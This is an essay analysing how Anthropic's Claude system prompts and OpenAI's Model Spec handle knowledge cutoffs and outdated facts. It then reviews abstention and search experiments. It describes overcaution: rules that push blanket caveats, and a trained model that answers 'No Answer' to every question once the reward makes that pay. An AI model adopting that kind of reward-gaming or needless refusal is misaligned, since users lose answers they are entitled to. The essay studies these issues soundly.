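Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) says Claude should answer "the way a highly informed individual in Jun 2026 would" if talking to someone from the current date, which Anthropic's software fills in. A journalist who comes home in November 2026 after five months without news is in a similar position. The journalist can name the capital of France without comment, but when asked who governs Britain, gives the name that was right in June and mentions having been away. The journalist can't know who won last night's match.

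The comparison replaces a long list of rules, because an informed adult already knows which facts change and roughly how fast. Anthropic's sentence gives Claude the cutoff and today's date, and leaves it to judge whether the fact in question changes. The sentence also makes clear that the two dates are different. Gemini 3 confused them when it denied that the year was 2025.

The comparison is less accurate about what Claude knows. The journalist remembers June 2026 well, but a model's knowledge of a particular subject can end long before its stated cutoff. Anthropic can allow for this by stating an earlier month. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) noticed that the prompt gave the cutoff as January 2025, although the training data ran to March. He guessed that the earlier date might stop Claude from answering confidently from incomplete information about the last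 two months. For Fable 5.1, the stated cutoff and the end of the training data are both June 2026, which leaves no such margin.

Claude also has to track two dates at once. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a model can correctly name the year in its system prompt and still use verb tenses that suit an earlier year. Anthropic put the current date near the beginning of older prompts. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, points out that Fable 5.1's core prompt gives the date only once, in the sentence about the informed individual, a few lines from the end. He attributes this to caching, which means processing the unchanging start of a prompt once and reusing the result. Caching works best when the parts that change come last.

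### The Fable 5.1 passage, rule by rule

For current news, including who holds an office, Anthropic instructs Claude to give its most recent information from before the cutoff, note that this may be outdated, and point to web search. Claude can follow this rule without giving a date. "It's Keir Starmer, though this may be outdated" and "In June 2026 it was Keir Starmer, though this may be outdated" follow it equally well, but only the second shows how old the information is.

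Fable 5.1's prompt also has two rules that Fable 5's did not. Claude should say when it can't verify a web address, figure, name or fact it gives, and should admit that it doesn't know when it has no real basis for one. These rules are aimed more at invented details than at outdated ones.

Near the end of the passage, Anthropic tells Claude to mention the cutoff only when relevant. In the next sentence, it tells Claude to give a warning and point to web search whenever what Claude knows "could be superseded". Claude can follow both instructions, though they seem to conflict. It can warn that a price may have changed without mentioning a cutoff, and if a fact has probably changed, the cutoff is relevant anyway.

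The word "could" is too broad, because almost any fact could change. Even a fact that lasts 50 years on average has about a 1% chance of ending within six months. Taken literally, the sentence would require Claude to give a warning when asked about the world's longest railway as well as the prime minister, and the limit on mentioning the cutoff would do little to prevent this. The rules work only if "could" means "is likely enough to matter to this person", and Anthropic doesn't say how likely that is.

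The passage as a whole also favours warnings, with six instructions to express doubt or admit a limit and only one to hold back. Elsewhere in the prompt, Anthropic asks for brief caveats, but this doesn't limit their number, and readers may stop noticing a warning that appears everywhere. A clearer rule would be to warn when there is a real chance that the fact has changed since the cutoff and the change would matter to the person asking.

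### A prime minister and the boiling point of water

Suppose somebody asks Fable 5.1 in late November 2026, with web search turned off, who the British prime minister is. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer on July 20, about three weeks after the model's cutoff, so a reply that follows the passage will name the wrong person but warn that the answer may have changed. A good reply would be, "In June 2026 it was Keir Starmer, but that may have changed, and a web search would settle it."

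A highly informed person could give a better answer. Britain has recently changed its prime minister about every 20 months, so the chance of a change within five months is roughly one in five. That person would say a change is a serious possibility and would mention any challenge to Starmer that was already in the news in June. The passage allows an answer like this but doesn't require it.

Without a search tool, Claude can't check any figure, so one of the new rules in Fable 5.1, read literally, would have it admit that it can't verify the boiling point of water. No such warning is needed, because water boils at 100°C at normal pressure and an informed person from any recent year would give the same answer. Anthropic presumably means figures that Claude is unsure of, but the rule doesn't include that condition.

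### When a user reports something newer

If a user mentions that Burnham is prime minister and asks for help with a letter to him, Fable 5.1 should neither confirm nor deny the claim, because it can't verify this without search.

Anthropic has revised its rule on events after the cutoff several times. In one version of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompt, Anthropic told Claude never to call such events unverified or rumours, and only to inform the user of its cutoff. A version from October 2024 or later let Claude discuss the event and its implications as the user presented them, without confirming or denying it and without repeating its cutoff. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) adds a reason, which is that Claude can't verify these claims if the search tool is off. Willison compares system prompts to warning signs, which hint that somebody once did what they forbid.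 If that is true here, earlier models probably did dismiss real news as rumour.

Neutrality keeps Claude from telling a well-informed user that something did not happen, and from accepting a false report of a resignation or a death as a premise of the conversation. It should not make Claude less helpful with the letter. Claude can write to Prime Minister Burnham as requested and, if it matters, add that the name comes from the user. The late 2024 wording explicitly allowed this. The current wording states only what Claude should avoid, so a cautious model might devote its reply to explaining that it can't confirm the appointment.

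The rule to neither confirm nor deny a claim also treats likely and unlikely claims alike. An informed person from June 2026 would readily believe that Britain had a new prime minister but would want strong evidence that it had abolished the office. To imitate that person, Claude would have to judge how plausible the claim is, but the rule suggests withholding that judgement. Anthropic does not indicate which instruction takes priority. A reasonable compromise would be for Claude to say how surprising the claim would have been at its cutoff, without saying whether it is true.

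### Facts that Anthropic adds itself

Anthropic sometimes uses the system prompt to fill a gap in Claude's knowledge. The Claude 4 prompt stated that Donald Trump had won the November 2024 election and was the current president. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Opus 4.6 prompt still had the line about the presidency. According to Willison, the model had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won in 2020, and without the line it would deny that he was president. Anthropic dropped the line from the prompt for Opus 4.7, whose cutoff is January 2026.

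On June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with US export controls. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned on July 1. These events came after Opus 5's cutoff at the end of May, so under the general rule Claude would have refused to confirm an announcement by its own developer. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes a notice that tells Claude to confirm the events. Willison says the notice is meant to prevent incorrect answers. It is a good example of how to supply a changeable fact, because it gives the dates and a link to the source, and adds that things may have developed since, so Claude should check for newer information if it can search.

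Anthropic has not always been so careful. In November 2025, Opus 4.5's prompt included the sentence "There are no other Anthropic products", which would become false at the next product launch. In January 2026, Anthropic added a new product, Cowork, and replaced that sentence with a note that details may have changed since the last edit.

### Towards searching first

The cutoff passage makes most sense when Claude cannot search, since Claude has little reason to direct a person to a tool it could use itself. Anthropic gives Claude separate instructions for its tools and leaves most of them out of the published core prompt. Willison found 6,471 tokens of search instructions in a leaked copy of the Claude 4 prompt. They told Claude to search only for information that was beyond its cutoff, changing rapidly or needed in real time. If Claude was unsure whether to search, it was supposed to answer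 and offer to search.

Anthropic's published prompt for Sonnet 4.5 has a stronger rule. Claude should search for current news without asking permission, especially for events that either happened or did not, such as deaths, elections and appointments. Under Haiku 4.5's prompt in the same archive, Claude should still advise the person to turn on web search.

The third-party document *Claude Opus 4.7* compares leaked app prompts for Sonnet 4.6, from March 20, 2026, and Opus 4.7, from April 17. The later prompt opens with a new block that requires Claude to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, however confident it is. The examples are who holds a role, what something costs, whether a law still applies and what is newest in a category. The block also forbids answering from memory and then offering to check, which the leaked 2025 instructions recommended for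 unclear cases.

This rule would improve on the reply Claude gave Wired in January 2026, when it first answered that Maduro's capture had not happened as of its cutoff and only then searched. Basing the decision to search on the kind of fact also fits the research, because a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer changes. Claude might then search when asked about limits on lead in workers' blood, if it recognized the question as one about current law.

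The evidence for the block's exact wording comes from leaks, so it is weaker than the evidence for the published prompts. The November 9 version of the core prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) does not contain the block. The block begins by stating that Claude has a web search tool, so Anthropic may add it only when search is on. A user's comparison from June 2026, *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, contains the same opening in at least one of its two prompts. Willison also quotes a passage from Opus 4.7's published April prompt that supports the block's general direction, since it instructs Claude to prefer using its tools over asking the person to look something up. That passage is absent from the November version.

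When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from its core prompt, the model replied that the rule came from additional blocks. It said these blocks also cover web search and citations, and depend on which features are on. A model's description of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one fits the leaks. Someone who reads only the published passage could therefore think that Claude mainly gives warnings, when it may be instructed to look up every present-day fact if search is on.

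Anthropic has published a stricter rule for children's doses of over-the-counter medicine. Since October 2026 at the latest, it has told Opus 5 to look up the product label when somebody asks about such a dose. If Claude can't find the label, it should give no number from memory and refer the person to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor. Claude responds to a question about a minister with its best answer and a warning, but that is not enough here because a small error could harm an infant.

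These prompts record what Anthropic wants Claude to do, but Claude may not always do it. Amani and colleagues tested the effect of search instructions by swapping them between OpenAI models. A researcher could run a similar test on Claude by asking the same questions with and without the cutoff passage and counting the dates, warnings and wrong names in the answers. This is possible because the app prompts don't apply when developers connect to the model directly.

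## OpenAI's Model Spec on outdated information

OpenAI sets out its general rules on outdated answers in the Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec, so the rules should still have some effect when another company builds a product on an OpenAI model. Anthropic's cutoff passage, by contrast, reaches Claude only through the prompt in Anthropic's apps.

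The Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of current models and is written mainly for people rather than models. OpenAI also warns that a model can give the right replies in training for the wrong reasons. For example, a model might learn to search when a question contains the word "latest" without learning which facts change.

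Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested how closely OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. They used 596 prompts covering 225 points, and GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The test had fewer than three prompts per point and did not yet include tool use, so it provides little evidence about whether a model will date a changeable fact or look it up.

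The rules and examples below come from the October 27, 2025 version of the Model Spec. OpenAI has revised it since, most recently on October 29, 2026.

### When a model should mention its doubt

OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to express uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". The assistant should also weigh how uncertain it is and how much harm a wrong answer could do, from slight embarrassment to serious physical injury. The rule covers a person who would check a minister's name if warned, as well as one who should heed a warning about a drug dose but might ignore it.

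The Model Spec's test depends on whether the doubt matters to the person asking, so it is narrower than Anthropic's instruction to warn whenever newer information "could" replace what Claude knows. For example, a tariff rate needs a caveat if an exporter is about to use it to set prices.

OpenAI lists outdated information as a separate cause of uncertainty, alongside gaps in knowledge or reasoning, unclear requests, predictions and questions that nobody can settle. Listing it separately is useful because the tests on EverGreenQA showed that a model's uncertainty doesn't reliably indicate whether an answer changes.

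Under the Model Spec, the assistant should by default express doubt in ordinary language, using suggested phrases such as "If my information is up to date", and avoid percentages. "In June 2026 it was Keir Starmer" is more informative and would also be acceptable, since a date is not a percentage.

The rule on uncertainty is a *guideline*, the lowest of the Spec's five levels of authority, and a developer or user can override it through the context of a request alone. If a program needs a single name to fill a field, the model may leave out the caveat. The rule on factual accuracy is one level higher, and only an explicit instruction overrides it. Under that rule, a model that lacks confidence should use a tool, hedge or explain that it can't give a confident answer. It should also leave out uncertain details that the reply doesn't need, so a letter to a ministry can begin "Dear Minister"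 without a name.

### The ranking of outcomes

To hedge is to qualify an answer with doubt, and a temporal caveat is one way of doing it. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

The Model Spec ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right answer, so a needless caveat makes a correct answer worse. If someone asks for the capital of France, a warning that the answer may have changed helps very little, because the answer is very unlikely to be wrong. The warning may also lead the reader to waste time checking the answer or to trust it less than they should.

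OpenAI applies the ranking to an evergreen fact in a pair of examples about MD5 hashes. An MD5 hash is a string of characters that a standard procedure calculates from a text, and it never changes for a given text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may have memorized it. OpenAI rates the correct hash as compliant if the model states it plainly, but as having "minor issues" if the model begins with "If I remember correctly". For the hash of "gremlin", which the model has not memorized, OpenAI accepts a reply that admits uncertainty and recommends a tool. OpenAI treats a wrong hash as a violation even if the model hedges, and as a worse violation if it doesn't.

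For the hash of "hello", OpenAI also accepts a reply in which the model recommends a tool, explains that the hash is widespread on the web and then gives it from memory. This hedge shows the reader where the answer comes from and how to check it. A good caveat about outdated information can do the same with a date and a suggestion to search.

OpenAI adds that the ranking is no reason to hide doubt. Sounding confident doesn't make a model right, so a model that always answers without hedging will produce some of the best outcomes and some of the worst. The best way to reply depends on how likely the model is to be right and how much better each outcome is than the next, but the ranking only puts the outcomes in order.

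### From the ranking to a decision

Suppose, as invented values, that the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.7, 0, -0.5 and -2. If $p$ is the chance that the answer is right, the average value of each kind of reply is

$$V_{\text{plain}} = p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$$

$$V_{\text{caveat}} = 0.7p - 0.5(1-p) = 1.2p - 0.5$$

$$V_{\text{decline}} = 0$$

The plain answer and the caveated one have equal value when $1.8p = 1.5$, so the caveated answer is better than the plain one when $p$ is below about 0.83. The caveated answer has zero value when $1.2p = 0.5$, so declining is better when $p$ is below about 0.42.

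The hypothetical model that gave Viktor Orbán a 48% chance of still being prime minister after the election should therefore name him with a caveat. That reply scores only 0.08 on average, but a plain answer would score -0.56. For a fact that lasts five years on average, with a constant risk of ending, adding a caveat becomes better than answering plainly about 11 months after the cutoff, assuming the model had the fact right at the cutoff.

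The same calculation works for other values. Let a right answer be worth $a$ without a caveat and $b$ with one, and let a wrong answer cost $d$ without a caveat and $c$ with one. The two thresholds are

$$p_{\text{caveat}} = \frac{d-c}{(d-c)+(a-b)}, \qquad p_{\text{decline}} = \frac{c}{c+b}$$

Here $d-c$ is the harm that a caveat prevents when the answer is wrong, and $a-b$ is the value it wastes when the answer is right. Higher stakes make wrong answers more costly, which raises both thresholds:

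| Cost of wrong answers | Add a caveat if $p$ is below | Decline if $p$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| As in the example | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Twice as high | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Ten times as high | 0.98 | 0.88 |

If a wrong answer were ten times as bad, a model that is 85% sure should decline, though in the original example it would answer without a caveat. Anthropic's rule on doses of children's medicine follows similar reasoning.

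The thresholds rise only because the value of a right answer stays the same in the table. If a right answer also became ten times as valuable, the thresholds would not change. This can happen in an emergency, when someone needs an answer quickly and can't get it elsewhere, so high stakes alone are not enough reason to decline.

A caveat can be the best choice at some level of confidence only if it removes a larger share of the harm from a wrong answer than of the value from a right one. In the example, it removes 75% of the harm and 30% of the value. Suppose instead that most readers take the name and ignore the warning, so that the harm from a caveated wrong answer is 1.8. A caveated answer is then never the best choice, and the model should answer plainly when $p$ is above about 0.67 and decline when it is below.

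### Where dates and searches fit

The ranking has no separate place for a claim that states the date it applies to. Such a claim can be true and still fail to give the current name. If the reader notices the date, it should do less harm than a caveated answer in the present tense.

Suppose that a dated claim is worth 0.7 if the fact still holds and -0.2 if it has changed. Making the dated claim is then better than declining to answer if the fact has more than about a 0.22 chance of still holding, compared with 0.42 for the general caveat. In the Orbán example, the dated claim has an average value of 0.23, compared with 0.08 for the general caveat. The -0.2 is also an invented value, but the dated claim would be better than the general caveat with any penalty smaller than 0.5.

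Search isn't in the ranking either, because it is a way of reaching the best outcome. OpenAI tells the assistant to use reasoning and tools to improve its confidence where appropriate. Suppose a search makes the answer right 95% of the time and the delay lowers the answer's value by 0.1. A plain answer after a search is then worth 0.75, which beats a plain answer from memory unless the model is already about 92% sure. It also beats any caveated answer from memory, since even a right one is worth only 0.7.

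### The population of Paraguay

The Spec's section on uncertainty has one example about an outdated fact, in which a user asks for the population of Paraguay. One reply says the population is "currently 6,109,644" and cites the 2022 census, and OpenAI marks it as a violation. In the compliant reply, the assistant searches the web and says the population was approximately 6,972,807 as of January 8, 2025, a figure the website Worldometer derived from United Nations data.

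The word "currently" is the main fault in the first reply. "Paraguay had about 6.1 million people at its 2022 census" would be sound, since it gives the year of the figure. OpenAI does not show how it would rate that wording, but a model without a search tool could hardly give a better answer.

OpenAI comments that the knowledge in the violating answer is likely out of date, but age can explain only part of the difference between the two figures. The second is 14% higher, and Paraguay's population would have had to grow by more than 4% a year to rise that much between 2022 and January 2025, which is exceptionally fast for a country. More likely, the two sources rely on different population estimates, and the newer page is not necessarily more accurate. A careful answer would give both figures and their sources.

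The compliant reply also uses "approximately" with a number exact to the last person. In the same section, OpenAI recommends round numbers for uncertain quantities, so "about 7 million, according to an estimate for January 2025" would follow the Spec better than the Spec's own example.

OpenAI also expects a search in an example where a user asks for the top three political issues facing the United States "today". After searching, the assistant begins its answer with "As of January 2025". Both examples show what to do when search is available, but neither shows a good answer from memory.

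### The baseball roster

The Spec gives an example with a date from memory in a different part, on clarifying questions. A user asks who is on the roster of "the giants", which could mean the baseball team in San Francisco, the football team in New York or the baseball team in Tokyo. OpenAI accepts a reply that asks which team the user means. If the assistant remembers that the user is a fan of the San Francisco team, OpenAI also accepts a reply that lists its players "As of August 2023". Without that context, the same kind of list is a violation.

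The bad reply is worse because it guesses the team, since both lists have the same date. The example shows that OpenAI considered a dated claim acceptable for a roster, but it is weak evidence that a date is enough. By October 2025 the list was more than two years old, and a roster changes far faster than the population of Paraguay, so by the reasoning of the Paraguay example, the assistant should have searched.

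In the Model Spec's example about why one company wants to buy another, the compliant reply ends by stating that "as of now" neither company has confirmed the reason. "Now" refers to the moment when the user reads the reply, but a model answering from memory can support the claim only up to its training cutoff. It should give the month of that cutoff instead.

### Telling users the cutoff

A model can tell users its knowledge cutoff even when the date comes from an otherwise private prompt. In its rules on confidential information, OpenAI tells the assistant to keep the full text of system and developer messages private by default, but it lists the knowledge cutoff, the model's identity and its available tools among the facts that are typically appropriate to share.

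The Model Spec allows the assistant to mention its cutoff but doesn't require it to do so in every reply. The rule against lying gives a stronger reason to mention it, because that rule also covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change what the user believes. The assistant should be open about its knowledge and confidence, especially where a reasonable user might be surprised. Someone who asks for a current tax rate could well be surprised to learn that the answer is 16 months old. Stating the cutoff helps only if the date is correct, and many models misstate their own.

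### False premises and the 2026 versions

In October 2025, OpenAI told the assistant to correct factual mistakes gently, and gave the example of a user who believes that the Earth is flat. This works well for facts that don't change, but it can go wrong when a user knows about something that happened after the model's cutoff. If the user mentions Prime Minister Andy Burnham, a model whose knowledge ends in June 2026 may "correct" a true statement. That would be a confident wrong answer, the worst outcome in the ranking. ChatGPT made this kind of mistake in January 2026, when it denied that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro.

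OpenAI revised its guidance on this point on August 18, 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* describe the change in one sentence, as clarifying how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". The distinction matters for recent events such as Burnham's appointment, which is unsupported by what the model learned but not false, unlike the claim that the Earth is flat. A model that can tell the two kinds of premise apart has a reason to search before it objects. However, the notes do not mention outdated information, so OpenAI may have had other cases in mind.

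The August version also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", but the release notes give only its title. A knowledge cutoff is a limit, so the section may affect when a model should mention one, but the title doesn't show whether OpenAI now requires a date, a general caveat or neither.

The October 2026 version changed more of the document. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as a reorganization around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this value includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its style rules. The style chapter of the 2025 text warned against both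 excessive hedging and repeated reminders that the assistant is an AI. That warning may therefore have been removed, but the ranking of outcomes was in a different chapter.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. This suggests that the general approach to uncertainty has survived, although the exact ranking and examples may have changed. Mowshowitz also objected that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. The older Paraguay example has the same weakness, because searching is an easy choice when a search tool is available. Deciding how to answer is harder for a model that has only the 2022 census figure.

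## Experiments on declining to answer and on searching

OpenAI would rather have a model decline than give a wrong answer, and Anthropic tells Claude to search for current news when it can. A model might not do what either company wants. Researchers have measured how often models decline questions they can't properly answer and whether searching improves their replies.

### Questions whose answers had changed

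*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. The questions come from 20 datasets and fall into six scenarios. In the first five, the question has no known answer, rests on a false assumption, is a matter of opinion, lacks context, or is unclear. The sixth, "stale", covers questions for which the answer in the training data may be out of date.

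The stale questions come at least partly from FreshQA, a regularly updated question set by Vu and colleagues. Kirichenko and colleagues compared its versions of October 28 and December 18, 2024, chosen to fall on either side of the latest training cutoff among their models. A model should abstain if the answer changed between the two versions and answer otherwise. The stale questions probably also include "temporal" questions from another dataset, CoCoNot, but this is uncertain because the paper's list marks stale and subjective datasets with the same letter.

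These labels fit some of the models badly. Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for Llama 3.1, so by October 2024 its training data was already ten months out of date. If an answer changed in March 2024 and then stayed the same until December, the benchmark labels the question as one Llama should answer, even though the answer it learned is wrong. The labels also depend on what happened to change within 51 days, which no model could determine. A model can learn that a television series' audience score changes often, and a warning would be sensible whether or not the score changed in that period.

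The definition of abstention is broad and includes any reply that expresses uncertainty, a lack of knowledge or a caveat, even if the reply also gives an answer. When an answer changes with time, a model can abstain by saying that it has no real-time information, or by giving an approximate answer with a disclaimer about its cutoff. For example, a model that names A as finance minister and mentions its cutoff counts as abstaining.

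Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention, answering yes or no. It agreed with people's labels 88% of the time and identified 83% of the replies that people had counted as abstentions. Its input also included the benchmark's own label for whether the model should abstain, along with a warning that the label might be wrong. Including the label is questionable because it could bias judgments of borderline replies and inflate the scores.

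### High scores on stale questions

Kirichenko and colleagues mainly report recall, the share of questions needing abstention on which a model did abstain. They give these figures for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Scenario | Recall |
|---|---|
| Stale | 95% |
| Unclear intent | 82% |
| Unknown answer | 79% |
| Subjective | 73% |
| Missing context | 69% |
| False premise | 53% |

They call performance on stale questions "saturated", meaning little room is left to improve. This doesn't fit their statement elsewhere that models struggle in every scenario except unknown answers. The 95% may also be imprecise. The same model scored 74% on stale questions in a smaller version of the benchmark, with 100 questions per dataset, probably because so few of the questions had answers that changed.

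Qwen 2.5 32B gave one successful reply when asked for the current audience score of a television series. It mentioned its last update in September 2023, said that it had no real-time access and directed the user to Rotten Tomatoes. This is a good reply, since an old score would be of little use. But a model that added a similar disclaimer to every reply would get perfect recall. When Pletenev and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to sort evergreen from mutable questions, it did only slightly better than chance. Its 95% recall may come more from a habit of adding disclaimers, or from words like "current", than from a good sense of which facts change.

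Such a habit should lower precision, which here is the share of abstentions that the labels mark as correct. Kirichenko and colleagues found that later stages of training reduced precision on stale questions in Tülu 3, a family of Llama-based models whose developers published each stage. However, under their labels, a warning about an audience score counts as a mistake if the score happened not to change in those seven weeks. Lower precision could therefore mean that the models warned about evergreen facts, or that they sensibly warned about mutable ones.

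Some failures had little to do with outdated information. When asked which incumbent president had most recently lost a bid for re-election, the small model OLMo 7B answered "President Hillary Clinton", though Clinton was never president.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a system prompt that raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models with little loss of precision. It contains a sentence nearly identical to Anthropic's, instructing the model to answer as a highly informed individual in December 2023 would. This is close to a test of Anthropic's wording, but the prompt combines that sentence with instructions to say "I don't know" when evidence is insufficient and to question false assumptions, so any of these could have caused the improvement. The sentence also refers to "the above date", but no date appears above it, so the models were given their supposed knowledge cutoff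 without the current date.

### Reasoning training

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the ordinary models from which their developers had built them:

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
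| s1.1 32B | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Abstention recall fell by 0.24 on average, which the paper reports as a drop of 24%, but the drop was about 35% relative to the starting values. The average covers all the datasets, most of which have nothing to do with dates, so it doesn't show how reasoning training affects warnings about outdated facts.

The researchers suspect that training rewards models for clear, correct answers and so discourages "I don't know". Their other results give this only weak support. Tülu 3's last training stage, which rewards correct answers to mathematical problems and other tasks that a program can check, reduced average recall by 0.02 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.01 in the 70-billion-parameter one. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 0.66, close to GPT-4o's 0.69. The two models with large drops learned mainly by imitating other models' written reasoning, so such rewards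 could have affected them only indirectly.

The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. When the judge could also read the reasoning, it found more abstentions, including more on questions that the model should have answered. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models show internal signs of recognizing that a problem can't be solved, but fail to decline it. If the same happens with changeable facts, a model could note in its reasoning that a minister may have left office and then answer with only the name. Neither study tested that case specifically.

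### Training a model to say "No Answer"

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models directly to abstain. They used TimeQA, a set of more than 20,000 questions about facts that change, each with a long passage to read. Easy questions, such as which title Jorge Cori received in 2009, give an explicit time. Hard ones use a vaguer period, such as the early 1980s. For questions that the passage doesn't answer, the correct reply is "No Answer". Asked to name Anna Karina's spouse from 1966 to 1967, GPT-4o gave Pierre Fabre, whom the dataset lists as her husband from 1968 to 1974.

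The training had two stages. First, OpenAI's o1 wrote step-by-step solutions, and the researchers kept the ones that reached the right answer, 2,119 for easy questions and 1,045 for hard ones. A small model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to imitate them. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote four replies to each question and a fixed rule scored them. Training then made the replies with above-average scores more likely. The main part of the score was

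$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if "No Answer" is correct and the model gives it} \\ \text{ROUGE-L} + \text{EM} & \text{if there is an answer and the model attempts it} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

ROUGE-L scores from 0 to 1 how closely a reply's wording matches the correct answer. EM is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. A reply could earn another 0.5 for having the right format.

This rule encourages guessing. A perfect answer scores 2 and a correct "No Answer" scores 1, while a wrong answer to an unanswerable question and a "No Answer" to an answerable one both score 0. Suppose the passage contains the answer with probability $a$, and the model would answer perfectly whenever it does. Answering scores $2a$ on average and abstaining scores $1-a$, so answering gives the higher expected score whenever $a$ is above one third.

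The table shows the percentage of questions for which each model's reply exactly matched the correct one, with the passage supplied:

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, before training | 8.1 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, after both stages | 43.4 | 35.8 |
| o4-mini | 44.1 | 37.1 |

Zhou and colleagues emphasize that their small model beat GPT-4o. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini did slightly better than their model on both sets without this training.

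The model's abstentions were much less reliable than its overall score suggests. Of the 2,866 questions in the easy test set, 322 have no answer. The trained model said "No Answer" 351 times and was right 123 times. It caught 38% of the unanswerable questions, and about two thirds of its abstentions were mistakes. On hard questions, reinforcement learning made the model abstain less often and answer more questions it should have declined.

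Adding more unanswerable questions didn't solve the problem. Such questions made up 12.4% of the easy training set, and when Zhou and colleagues raised the share to 50%, the model said "No Answer" to every question in the test. The reward encouraged this, because always abstaining earned an average of 0.5 per question on the balanced data without reading the passage, whereas it would have earned 0.12 on the original data.

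The training also transferred poorly. On 3,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that doesn't focus on time, the untrained model declined to answer 83% of the unanswerable questions but also 71% of the answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on easy TimeQA questions, it declined only 11 of the 1,531 unanswerable questions and 4 of the answerable ones.

The larger difficulty for dating answers is that "No Answer" in TimeQA means only that the passage doesn't supply one. One question with this label asks for Paula Hitler's family name after April 1957. She had one, but the passage presumably doesn't give it, and a model can discover this by reading carefully. But a model answering from memory about a finance minister has an answer that was right when its training data ended, and nothing in its memory can show whether that answer has since changed.

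"No Answer" is the right reply to the question about Karina's spouse in 1966, but a dated claim is more useful for the question about the minister. The training rule doesn't reward dated claims, so this kind of training probably wouldn't teach a model to date its answers.

### When more searching stops helping

A model with a search tool can often find a current answer instead of warning that its old one may be out of date. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) studied the downsides of relying on search too much. They define *over-searching* as continuing to search after further searches have stopped improving the result. This includes looking up something the model can answer correctly without searching, and searching for an answer that can't exist yet, such as who will be US president in 2075.

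Their test has 1,188 questions. Half are answerable, and the other half have unknown answers, false premises or too little context. Nine models answered them with and without access to a copy of Wikipedia from August 2025. With access, a model could make up to ten searches per question. To compare costs, the researchers calculated *tokens per correctness*:

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum \left(g + 0.25x + 500s\right)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

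For each question, the model writes $g$ tokens, reads $x$ tokens and makes $s$ searches. The sum covers all questions, including those the model gets wrong. A response is correct if it gives the right answer to an answerable question or abstains on an unanswerable one. A lower TPC is better.

Xie and colleagues count each search as 500 tokens, which looks too low. They base this weight on prices of 60 cents per million output tokens and 5 dollars per thousand searches. At those prices, one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens, so a paid search service would cost far more than they estimate.

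These are the averages for the nine models:

| Measure | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Tokens per correctness | 382 | 765 |

The paper reports a 24.0% gain in accuracy and a 12.8% loss in abstention, both relative to the starting values. In percentage points, the gain is 13.3 and the loss is 7.0. Most of the loss in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes 3 with three billion parameters, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models fell from 52.7% to 50.2% on average, though one of them, Kimi K2, improved slightly.

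Searching still does harm in individual cases. When Kimi K2 was asked for the latest coordinates of the lost city of Atlantis without search, it replied that nobody had ever shown Atlantis to exist, but after one search it gave coordinates for a rock formation in Mauritania. Documents seldom state that something is unknown, so a search tends to return material that looks like an answer. Only 13% to 22% of the documents that the models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated any problem with the question. The models declined at least 89% of the time when every retrieved document indicated a problem, and at most 20% of the time when none did.

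In a separate test, the first few searches brought nearly all the benefit. Without searching, o4-mini got 57.4% of all questions right, compared with 59.9% with at most one search and 60.9% with at most three. Raising the limit from three to 19 roughly doubled the cost without improving accuracy.

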